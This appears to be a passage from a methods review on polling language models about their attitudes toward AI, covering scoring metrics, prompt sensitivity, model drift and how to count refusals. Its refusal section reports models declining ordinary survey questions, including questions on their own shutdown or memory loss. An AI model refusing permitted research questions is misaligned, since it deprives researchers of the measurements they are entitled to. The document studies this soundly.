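The last way is to let the model reply in free text and then sort each reply into one of the poll's options. This is closest to how people use chatbots, but it adds a sorting step. Ahnert and colleagues had the same model write and sort the replies. A reply that discusses both sides without taking a position may end up under "equally concerned and excited" because the sorter has to pick an option.

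Ahnert and colleagues compared eight versions of these methods, using ten models and 32 million simulated answers. They gave the models descriptions of real people and had them predict how those people had voted in one American and two German elections, and how they had answered seven Pew questions on social and cultural change. They then compared the predictions with what the people had said.

Asking the model to state a distribution of answers consistently came closest to the actual distribution within groups. Making the model pick one of the listed options was generally best for predicting individuals' answers. Reading the model's probabilities worked about as well with some larger models but poorly with small ones, and it produced more unusable answers. Having the model reason first did not consistently help.

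The choice of method mattered much more for votes than for attitudes. Compared with reading the first token's probabilities, making the model pick an option raised the accuracy score for individuals, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.15 to 0.24 on the three elections but by less than 0.02 on the Pew questions, which are more like questions about AI. The best method on the Pew questions, reasoning and then picking an option, raised the score by about 0.05.

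The methods also differ in how much their results depend on the order and lettering of the options. Ahnert and colleagues asked each question with the options in two orders, and with and without letters. Among the largest models, answers from first-token probabilities agreed poorly across these versions, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Picking an option scored 0.74, and sorted free text scored 0.76. These open-weight models, which anyone can download, have up to 70 billion parameters and are smaller and older than the leading chatbots of late 2026, whose answers may well vary less across versions.

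Ahnert and colleagues were testing how well a model predicts people's answers, and stated distributions matched those answers best. They could still be the worst choice for a researcher who wants the model's own view. A model asked for percentages may well draw on what it knows about polls, and it would then be predicting people's answers even though the prompt asked for its own view.

Even when the prompt named no country, Liu and colleagues asked the model for percentages and showed it five example distributions as a format guide. GPT-5's average score of 0.862 across 66 countries and regions may therefore partly reflect how well it can predict what people tend to say, rather than how it would answer if asked for its opinion. One way to check would be to ask the same question many times, requesting a single answer each time. If the model states 50% for "more concerned" but picks that option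 on 2% of runs, the stated figure doesn't describe its own behaviour.

Researchers must also decide whether to ask each question in a fresh conversation. People answer a poll as a series, so earlier questions can influence their later answers. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models imitate 7,530 American survey respondents who rated 16 social groups on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked the questions in separate conversations, one after another in the same conversation, or all at once. A large Llama model's answers differed from people's by an average of 14.7 points with separate conversations and 13.6 points when it received all the questions at once. Asking everything at once also took less than half the computing time. However, some of the smaller models matched people's answers better with separate conversations.

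### How OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA score a match

The standard way to compare the two distributions comes from Santurkar and colleagues. In 2023 they assembled OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, with the respondents' answers. They put the questions to models, read the probability of each option letter, and calculated how far the resulting distribution was from the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

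Very little of OpinionQA is about AI. The closest items come from a 2017 survey on automation and driverless vehicles, with questions about machines doing many human jobs, driverless cars, robot caregivers for older people, and computer programs that evaluate job applicants. A few more, from a 2018 survey about life in 2050, are about whether robots and computers will do much of the work people do now. All of them predate ChatGPT, and Pew's item on excitement and concern is too recent to be in the collection. A model's overall OpinionQA score is therefore almost no evidence of its attitude to AI, and researchers who want to measure that attitude with the same method have to supply newer questions.

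The method measures the gap on each item with the Wasserstein distance. One can think of each distribution as a pile of answers along a scale, with the options numbered from 1 to $N$. The distance is the least amount of moving needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving 10% of the answers by one step costs 0.1 and moving them by two steps costs 0.2. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, when all the answers have to travel from one end to the other. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum, subtract the result from 1, and average over all $Q$ items:

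$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(1-\frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right)$$

Here $W_q$ is the distance on item $q$ and $N_q$ is the number of options for that item. A score of 1 means the model's distribution matches people's exactly on every item.

The formula treats the steps between options as equal, so moving an answer from "more excited" to "equally both" counts as the same distance as moving it from "equally both" to "more concerned". Nobody has shown that people see the options this way. Dividing by $N-1$ also makes answers look more similar on items with more options. A distance of half a step gives a score of 0.75 with three options and 0.875 with five, so two studies can report different scores partly because one chose questions with more options.

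For GlobalOpinionQA, their collection of international survey questions, Durmus and colleagues used 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. This measure compares each of the two distributions with their average, option by option, and ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "more concerned", a model that always answers "equally both" and a model that always answers "more excited" are both at the largest possible Jensen–Shannon distance from that country. The Wasserstein distance is twice as large for the second model, because "more excited" is twice as far from "more concerned" as "equally both" is.

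Ignoring order makes sense for questions whose answers have no order, such as which party someone voted for. Ahnert and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance for Pew's rating scales and the total variation distance for votes. The total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, counting every change equally.

### A worked example

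Among people who answered the question in Pew's June 2026 poll, the shares were 0.092 for "more excited", 0.378 for "equally concerned and excited" and 0.531 for "more concerned", which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The table compares these shares with four invented respondents. The last column gives the difference, in steps, between each respondent's average position on the scale and the public's.

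| Respondent | Excited | Both | Concerned | Wasserstein distance | Score | Difference in mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US public | 0.092 | 0.378 | 0.531 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.539 | 0.731 | 0.539 toward excited |
| Model B, always "both" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 0.439 toward excited |
| Always "concerned" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.561 | 0.719 | 0.561 toward concerned |
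| Equal thirds | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.439 | 0.781 | 0.439 toward excited |

To turn model A's answers into the public's, 0.108 has to move from "excited" to "both", since A has 0.20 in "excited" and the public has 0.092. Another 0.431 has to move from "both" to "concerned", since A has 0.10 in "concerned" and the public has 0.531. The total is 0.539. Both moves are in the same direction, so the difference in means is also 0.539.

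To match the public, a 0.092 share of Model B's answers would have to move from "both" to "excited" and a 0.531 share from "both" to "concerned". The Wasserstein distance adds these shifts, giving 0.622. The difference in means is only 0.439 because the shifts go in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Model B is therefore farther from the public than Model A by Wasserstein distance, but closer by difference in means.

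The difference in means, or the share who choose each option, shows whether a model leans towards AI. The Wasserstein distance can't show this because it has no direction. Model A and the respondent who is always concerned get nearly the same score, 0.731 and 0.719, although Model A is much more hopeful than the public and the respondent is more worried. The distance is better for checking whether a model reflects the range of opinion, because a mean doesn't show that a model like Model B has no range at all.

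Averaging the difference in means over several items can also hide errors. If a model's answers are too hopeful about jobs and too worried about elections by the same amount, its average difference is zero. Its Wasserstein score will still reflect both errors.

The last row of the table shows that a high score does not necessarily mean substantial agreement with the public. Choosing an option at random scores 0.781, higher than either model A or model B. A score of 0.8 on this item is therefore hardly better than chance.

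Scores therefore need a baseline. Santurkar and colleagues used the differences between groups of people, and found that the gap between models and demographic groups was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model matches a country's opinions better than the average opinion of all countries does. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had raw scores of 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, but it matched most countries less closely than that average did, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, for which its raw scores were high.

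Real people would also do badly on this measure. An American scored as if they were a model, and giving the same answer every time, would get 0.719 if they were more concerned and 0.281 if they were more excited. The average across the whole public would be 0.668, lower than the score of either invented model. The score measures how well a respondent reproduces the whole population's spread of answers, which no individual does, so a low score is not evidence that a model's opinions are unusual.

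### What the spread of one model's answers can stand for

A model scores higher when its answers are spread like people's, and that spread depends partly on the sampling temperature. Model A's shares of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 might come from asking it a thousand times at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the same model would always give its most likely answer, "both", giving it the same shares as model B. Its score would fall from 0.731 to 0.689, and its lean towards excitement would shrink from 0.539 to 0.439 steps. Any comparison that uses repeated answers should therefore report the temperature.

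Unlike a single run, repeated runs show how strongly a model favours one option over the others, given a particular prompt and setting. If it picks "both" on 99% of runs, a user who asks the same question in the same way will almost certainly get that answer. At 40%, two users may easily get opposite impressions of where the model stands.

A split in a model's answers can mean something different from a split among people. When 52% of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about AI, most of them would probably say so again next week, and their reasons differ from those of the 9% who are more excited. If a model gives that answer on 52% of its runs, the variation between runs may be due only to random sampling.

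A model's runs also differ from a group of people in how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a model's runs on one question answer "more concerned", and half of its runs on another predict fewer jobs. If each answer comes from a separate conversation, the answers are independent, so about a quarter of randomly matched pairs would contain both. Among people, the overlap would probably be larger, because someone who is worried about AI is probably also more likely to expect job losses. A model's answers could therefore match the public's percentages on every question without reproducing the relationships between people's answers. Asking all the questions in one conversation lets earlier answers influence later ones, but the model's answers may then be more consistent with each other than a person's would be.

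Running the model more times reduces the random error in the estimate of the model's answers, but not the difference between its answers and people's. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a poll of people drawn at random, ten times as many respondents would cut the sampling error by about two thirds.

According to a summary on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), Jahn, Klinke and colleagues found the same thing in *Consistently Wrong* when they repeated a whole study. They ran a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three samples of real people. The synthetic samples could reproduce their own earlier results surprisingly well without reproducing the human results equally well. Likewise, a narrow margin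 of error around a model's answer to Pew's item would show only that the researcher has measured the model precisely.

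## How much does the result depend on the wording and format of the prompt?

A model's answer to a survey question can change even when the prompt is altered in ways that preserve the question's meaning. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Reordering the answer options often has a large effect, while replacing a few words with synonyms usually has little. If a researcher uses only one version of a question, the result may reflect that version as much as the model, even if the question is repeated thousands of times.

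### Which changes matter most

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026), Kamal, Patwary and colleagues gave models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) three sets of factual questions and three sets about beliefs and values. They told the models to pick exactly one option and set the temperature to 0 so that answers would not vary at random. They then altered each prompt in seven ways and calculated consistency, the share of versions of a question that got the most common answer. A score of 1 means every version got the same answer.

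| Change to the prompt | Consistency, factual questions | Consistency, belief questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels, such as 1, 2, 3 for A, B, C | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
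| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Answers to belief questions were less stable than answers to factual questions under every kind of change. Kamal and colleagues suggest that the correct answer to a factual question constrains the model, whereas on a matter of opinion the model may use the wording or layout as a cue for how to respond.

The scores for option order look suspiciously low. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of questions from two of the same factual tests. Their least stable model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answer at least once on 55% of the questions in one test and 30% in the other. That implies a consistency of at least 0.59 and 0.78 respectively, well above 0.485. Kamal and colleagues don't give the sizes of their models, so they may have used weaker ones. Their scoring may also have compared option letters instead of contents in some cases, because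 they describe tracking the correct answer through each shuffle and belief questions have no correct answer.

Models also differ in which change affects their answers most. Kreutner and colleagues report that 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers stayed fully stable when the options were reversed, but only 55% did when the question was paraphrased. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, with 50% stable under reversal and 66% under paraphrasing. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was far less stable under both changes, at 8% and 16%.

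### Option order and labels

A model that answers with a letter or number may favour a particular token, whichever option it stands for. An option's position can have a separate effect, perhaps because some models give more weight to the text that comes last.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that models' tendency to pick certain option letters can badly distort survey results. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and measured the probability each model assigned to each option letter. All the models had a marked tendency to pick "A", especially the small ones. With GPT-2, reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex could change the responses from mostly male to mostly female.

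Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then asked each question with its options in many different orders and averaged the results. This cancelled the bias, but the base models' averaged answers were split almost evenly on every question. This may explain some earlier findings about whose opinions models share, because a model that answers almost at random will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Census questions are an odd test for a model, which has no sex or health insurance, but the researchers found the same pattern with other surveys that earlier studies had used.

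Reversing the order of the answer options can reverse a study's conclusion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three models on answers to Pew questions. They varied how many answers matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, and how many matched that of another, such as Republicans. The more answers came from one group, the more the model agreed with it. The researchers then reversed the options but left the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in place. In most cases, training on more of a group's answers now made the model look less like that group. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain numbers as well as certain opinions.

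That result is partly due to the design, because all the training examples used numbered options. But Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested three chat models without this training, using five versions of the prompt. On average, the models' answers with the options reversed differed from their answers to another version on 47% to 51% of questions. Their answers to the original version differed from those to another version on 36% to 39%.

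Option order affects some newer models less. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a 2026 study of how models change their answers under pressure, found mostly small order effects. The main exception was gpt-5-mini, which leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly, and towards the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Because a model's order bias can change with the answer format, a researcher can't measure it once and apply the same correction to every result.

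Order effects on single questions may cancel out over a long questionnaire. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV chose between pairs of statements. It made the same choice 98.6% of the time when given an identical request twice, but swapping the two statements changed its choice in 8.8% of cases. The overall scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.982. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options likewise moved a summary measure of stance only from 0.570 to 0.584. Order effects have less chance to cancel out in a study that measures attitudes toward AI with only one or two questions.

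### Paraphrases and reversed statements

Two words with the same meaning can have different associations in a model's training text. A model might continue "the spread of AI" in a more worried tone than "the increased use of AI", because people also write about the spread of diseases.

*The Generation Gap* (2024) asked models 249 questions from the World Values Survey, with eight versions of each question. Answers differed between versions on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5% of them, more than half the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. Many of the changes were therefore small steps along a scale, and simply counting them would exaggerate how much the answers varied.

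Reversing a statement is a harder test because it exposes a tendency to say yes or no regardless of the content. If a model agrees both that AI will do more good than harm and that it will do more harm than good, its answers are evidence only of a tendency to agree.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether various actions were wise, and most of the models were cautious. Five paraphrases, such as whether the action was "appropriate", barely changed this. The paper then tried three reversed wordings, such as whether the action was unwise or a mistake. Seven models kept their stance under all three. Five of these had said yes to "wise" on 19% to 36% of questions and said yes to the reversed wordings on 75% to 90%. But three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched sides under all three, which suggests that their caution had mostly been a preference for the word "no". Testing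 only paraphrases would have missed this.

### What comes before the question

Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation. It can change an answer because it is part of the text that the model continues. The model may answer the same question differently after "You are a helpful assistant" than after "You are taking an opinion survey". A chatbot's system prompt may run to many pages, so a researcher who queries the underlying model without it may get different answers from those the public sees.

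Earlier questions and answers are also part of the prompt. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how one answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models. The questions came in pairs, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong set the model's first answer to yes or no and measured how much this changed the log-odds of a yes to the second question. (An increase of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.) The yes and no versions of each conversation differed in a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the log-odds.

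The supplied answer shifted the model's internal state in largely the same direction across topics. When Armstrong removed this direction, at most 17% of the effect remained, whereas removing a random direction left most of it. The models' later use of this information varied more. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the internal circuit involved.

None of these questions was about AI, but the same mechanism could make a model more likely to express concern about AI if it has just predicted job losses, even without an instruction to be consistent.

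### Language and reasoning

Text in different languages comes from different populations, so a model might express German opinions in German and American ones in English. Translation can also change the question, since another language may have no exact equivalent of "concerned".

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models in English, German and Czech. The results depended a lot on how the models answered, including whether they reasoned first and whether the program sampled their words at random or always took the most likely one. Changing how they answered produced similar patterns in all three languages.

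A model from the French company Mistral appeared close to Americans or far from them depending on whether its answers were randomly sampled. Libovický measured the average squared difference between the model's answers and Americans', with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the model reasoned before answering, the difference was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 without it. For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. Without sampling, the model was therefore nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans were from Iranians.

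Asking a model to reason before it answers can change the answer, because its choice then depends on the reasons it has just written. This may make the choice depend more on what the options mean, but an argument that happens to come up early can also make the model more likely to choose one of them. Hanna and Feng tested this on factual questions by changing the order of the options. When GPT-4.1 mini was asked to reason, the share of questions on which its answer changed with the order fell from 20% to 13%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share stayed at around 54%. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning also made models less likely to give an answer that fitted none of the options. For one small model, the number of such answers fell from 116 to 44 out of 3,160.

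### Averaging over prompts

The usual remedy is to ask each question in several versions and average the results. Three answer options have only six possible orders, so a researcher can use them all. With more options, rotating them so that each appears once in every position needs fewer versions. For five options, rotation takes 5 versions, while using every possible order takes 120.

Averaging over answer orders cancels a model's bias toward a position in the list, but it can also make a model with no opinion look evenly divided. For example, a model that always picks the last option would choose each of Pew's three answers a third of the time after rotation, and would get the same similarity score as random guessing. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

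It is also best to write several paraphrases in advance, have people check that they mean the same thing, and include some reversed statements. Keeping only the version whose answers come closest to people's builds the desired result into the method, and may not even find the most human-like answers. The setup that brought the Mistral model closest to Americans on individual questions did badly at matching the correlations between their answers to different questions. By Libovický's measure, its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while no two countries he compared were more than 0.95 apart.

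An invented example shows why the number of prompts matters more than the number of runs. Suppose a researcher writes ten equally good versions of Pew's item. The model answers "more concerned" on 62% of runs with the first version, and on 35, 48, 71, 40, 55, 28, 66, 44 and 51% with the others. The average across all ten is 50%. A researcher who ran only the first version 10,000 times would report 62% with a margin of error of 1 point.

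That margin is correct for the first version of the question, but it ignores the chance that another version would have given a different result. With $P$ versions and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{PR}$$

Here $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation between versions, about 14 points in this example, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation between single runs of the same version, about 48 points. Increasing the number of runs, $R$, shrinks only the second term. With one version, the first term stays at 14 squared, so a realistic margin would be about 27 points.

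| Design | Total runs | 95% margin of error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 version, 10,000 runs, ignoring differences between versions | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 versions, 1,000 runs each | 10,000 | 9.9 |
| 10 versions, 100 runs each | 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 40 versions, 25 runs each | 1,000 | 5.4 |

Cutting the number of runs by 90% hardly changes the margin of error, but spreading the remaining runs over four times as many versions of the prompt nearly halves it. The last row assumes the extra versions vary as much as the first ten. Even then, the margin covers only versions like the ones the researcher thought of.

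Researchers making a claim about attitudes towards AI in general have to account for variation between questions, because a different set of questions might have given a different average. If every question uses the same template, adding questions won't remove the template's effect. A claim about language models in general also has to account for variation between models, and ten models from one company probably provide less evidence than ten from different companies. A multilevel regression, which has a separate variance term for each source of variation, can estimate how much comes from runs, prompts, questions and language models.

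Ignoring this structure can produce false confidence in real studies as well. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in a startup, and varied the founder's name and university. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared from GPT-4.1's decisions between September 2025 and September 2026. When Facchini treated the 10,800 decisions as independent, this change was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the decisions involved only 36 names, and a test that accounted for this gave p = 0.13.

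### How long a result lasts

Facchini mainly asked whether an audit of a model still holds a year later. Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way. Two had been retired, and the fourth was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 with exactly the same prompts, but the model's overall pattern of preferences had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, although that drop was not significant on its own once the test allowed for the small number of names. Five weeks later the advantage was 0.38, so the model had been fairly steady over the shorter period. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model itself or only how it ran.

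Newer models still favored founders from elite universities, but by different amounts. These founders had an advantage in all 16 runs of the audit, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. DeepSeek's newer model favored them mostly by funding them more often, whereas the older one had given them more money. Google also began to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some providers promise no notice before such changes, while others promise up to six months.

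Companies that can change a model's investment decisions can change its opinions about AI just as easily. A finding that models are more hopeful than the public might hold across several versions, but a figure such as "20 points more hopeful" applies only to one version on one date. Researchers should report the exact version, the date and the settings, and repeat a few questions later to check for changes. With an open-weight model, they can also keep a copy and run it again unchanged.

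### Whether people are any more consistent

People are sensitive to order and wording too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among people asked about each man first, 50% said Clinton was honest and 68% said Gore was. Among those asked about him second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3.

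People also sometimes change their answers when the question stays the same. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), respondents who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Simulated respondents built with several standard methods switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, while those built with the paper's proposed method switched in 7.4%.

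People's survey answers also depend on wording, so the fact that a model's answers sometimes depend on the prompt doesn't by itself show that the model has no attitudes. If models reacted to wording as people do, the comparison with the public would also remain valid, because asking both the same question in the same way would shift both sets of answers equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.

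Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models react to changes in a question's wording and format as people do. They took questions from Pew surveys and made 2,578 pairs of original and altered versions. Some of the changes, such as reversing the order of the options or inviting the respondent to agree, are known to affect people's answers, while others, such as typing errors, are known not to. They asked each of nine models every question 50 times.

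No model responded as people do to all the changes that affect people's answers, and every model reacted to some of the errors that people ignore. Training with human feedback seemed to make models more sensitive to these errors. When both the base and chat versions of a model reacted significantly, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version. Tjuatja and colleagues tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now old, so their exact results may not hold for current models.

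Later comparisons are mixed. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order of the information slightly affected GPT-4o's judgments but not Claude's or people's. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that changing the order of housing questions shifted the results for four models but had no detectable effect on people. The researchers did not directly test the difference between models and people, so this doesn't prove that the models were more sensitive.

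A change of wording usually moves the total in a poll of people by a few points, because respondents differ and many would give the same answer to either version. A single model has no such variety, so its results can be less stable even where the average effect is the same size. Kang found that a small Qwen model put nearly all its probability on one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When a model is that certain, a new label or a different order may have no effect, or it may move the whole response distribution from one answer to the other.

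## How should refusals, hedges and middle answers be counted?

A model may respond to a poll question without choosing any of the options, and the researcher must then decide how to count the reply. In the invented example below, a model's 100 replies can be scored as 75% or 30% positive about AI, depending only on how the researcher treats its refusals.

### What models do instead of choosing

A model can refuse to discuss the question, say that as an AI it has no opinions, or write a balanced essay that never reaches a choice. It can pick a middle option that lets it avoid taking a side. It can also produce something unreadable, such as a reply that the software cut off halfway.

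The same reply often fits more than one of these categories. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave models political propositions without requiring them to choose an option, and two of the researchers read 100 of the replies that had picked none. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. But 63 contained arguments for both sides of the proposition and 22 contained arguments for one side, while 6 were refusals to answer. A program that searches for a chosen option would count all 100 as non-answers, although 85 included arguments about the proposition.

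Refusals are also hard to define precisely. The two readers always agreed on whether a reply contained the disclaimer about opinions, but in 18 cases they classified the rest of the reply differently. In 10 of those, only one reader classified the reply as a refusal.

Unreadable replies are a technical problem, but they can be as common as refusals. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that concern the models themselves, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63% of the time and refused 18% of the time. Hermes, an open-weight model, gave usable answers only 37% of the time but refused 1% of the time. Most of its other replies were malformed, and many had reached the length limit. A higher limit might fix much of the problem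 with Hermes, but it would not reduce Claude's refusals.

Refusals also depended on the question format. Hung used five formats. Models gave usable answers 72% of the time when they had to state how much of one outcome they would trade for another, and 92% of the time when the format described downsides in words of increasing severity. A refusal rate from one format is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would refuse in another.

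Evasion is hardest to detect in middle answers because they look valid. In the trading format, every answer from Claude that Hung could score was zero, as were 96% of Gemini's. A zero could mean that the model would not make the trade or that it was avoiding the question. "Equally concerned and excited" could likewise be a real opinion or an evasion. A researcher can add a "not sure" option to see whether the share of middle answers drops, or ask about excitement and concern separately.

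### How pollsters count people who don't answer

Pollsters decide in advance whether to offer a "not sure" option. In August 2024, Pew Research Center offered one when it asked what impact AI would have on the United States over 20 years, and 16% of the public chose it. In the same poll, the item on excitement and concern had no such option, and only 1% gave no answer. The questions differ, but many unsure people probably pick another answer when "not sure" isn't offered.

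Pew counts people who skip a question online or refuse it by telephone as "no answer". It also counts people who say on the telephone that they don't know, but only when the list of answers doesn't include "not sure".

None of these categories quite fits a model that says it has no opinions because it is an AI. A person who answers "not sure" hasn't made up their mind, whereas the model's disclaimer implies that the question doesn't apply to it. A closer comparison might be a judge who declines to comment on politics, since the judge may have a firm opinion and the refusal shows only how judges are expected to behave.

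Pollsters can use weighting to partly correct for people who never take the survey, but a researcher who polls one model can't, because no other respondent can stand in for it.

### Five ways to count the same replies

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether AI will be good for the country and gets 30 positive answers, 10 negative ones and 60 refusals. In Pew's 2024 poll, 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country.

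| Treatment | Positive share | Gap from the public's 17% | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the refusals | 75% | 58 points | The refusals would have split like the other replies |
| Count refusals as a category | 30% | 13 points | A refusal is an answer in its own right |
| Report bounds | 30% to 90% | 13 to 73 points | Each refusal could have been either positive or not |
| Force a choice | Needs new replies | Unknown | The instruction reveals a preference and doesn't create one |
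| Code the free text | Depends on the text | Unknown | The text shows a stance and the coder reads it correctly |

Dropping the 60 refusals leaves 40 replies, of which 30 are positive. This assumes that the refusals would have been 45 positive and 15 negative answers, which nothing in the data supports. A model whose training discouraged alarming statements might refuse mainly when its answer would have been negative. A model that refused 99 times and gave one positive answer would count as 100% positive.

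Leaving out the model's refusals also makes the comparison with the public unfair, because Pew's 17% is a share of everyone who took the poll, including the 33% who expected equally positive and negative effects and the 16% who were not sure. It would be more consistent to leave out these people as well. Among Americans who took a side, about a third were positive, so the gap would fall from 58 points to about 42.

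Counting refusals as a separate category most closely matches how Pew calculates its percentages. However, readers could mistake the 30% for a lack of enthusiasm unless the researcher also reports that only 10% of replies were negative.

The researcher calculates the bounds by assuming first that none of the refusals would have been positive, and then that all of them would. The distance between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, so they are much more informative when a model refuses 2% of the time than when it refuses 60%. Even here, the model gives positive answers more often than the public does, because the lower bound stays above the public's 17% after allowing for about 9 points of sampling error.

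The bounds don't show whether the model is more or less positive than Pew's AI experts, of whom 56% expected a positive impact. The model would match the experts if 26 of its 60 refusals had been positive answers. The bounds also don't show whether the model is more favourable than the public on balance. If all 60 refusals had been negative answers, negative answers would lead positive ones by 40 points, compared with 17 points among the public.

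Calculating bounds means treating a refusal as a missing answer. This usually makes sense for a person who skips a question. But if a model almost always declines to take a position, declining may be its normal behaviour, and the upper bound describes answers users would almost never see.

Reading the refusals can narrow the bounds considerably. If the 60 refusals were like the replies that Röttger and colleagues read, about 38 would contain arguments for both sides and 13 for one side, leaving 9 with no readable position. The 38 may not belong with the public's "equally positive and negative" answers, because people who chose that option were predicting that good and bad effects would balance out, whereas a model's reply that lists both may not be a prediction.

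Forcing a choice means running the poll again with a stricter instruction. The result could fall outside the bounds, because the instruction might also change the 40 replies that already contained a choice.

For most purposes, it is probably best to report every category alongside the bounds and to treat forced answers as a separate measurement.

### What researchers lose by dropping refusals

Dropping refusals matters more because they are rarely spread evenly over models and questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each. It asked for a number on the survey's scale but accepted replies in any form. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for a large Mistral model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models don't consistently refuse more or less than older ones. Claude Opus's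 rate rose from 8.5% in the previous version, while OpenAI's fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.2 to 4.6% for GPT-5.5.

Wightman and colleagues then kept only the questions that every model had answered. This removed eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. Four of the eight were also among those that people most often left blank, so some questions may be difficult or sensitive for both people and models.

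Removing these questions changed the models' average similarity to Europeans by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reassuring for a long survey on many subjects, but in a short survey about AI, the controversial questions may be the ones the researcher most wants to study.

Refusals can also distort a comparison when researchers use personas or ask for forecasts. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave models a survey on the stigma of abortion and had them answer as various women. It reports that only Llama-3.1-8B refused, most often for personas who combined traits such as being young, religious, less educated and non-white. Leaving those personas out would remove the people whose experiences the survey was designed to capture.

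*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. Although the question was about other people's opinions, Claude 3 Haiku often declined to answer, saying it avoided partisan predictions. The study included only models that gave usable percentages, and it warns that these may be the models most willing to make confident forecasts.

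In experiments, refusals can depend on the treatment. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that the share of missing answers varied with the information in the prompt, and that the pattern differed between models. If a researcher shows a model good or bad news about AI and then drops the refusals, the model's opinion may appear to change only because different replies remain.

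### What happens when researchers stop forcing a choice

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, a quiz with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the papers used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues argued that if a model has to be pushed into taking a side, the side it takes is poor evidence of its political values. Much of the later criticism of forced choice stems from their work.

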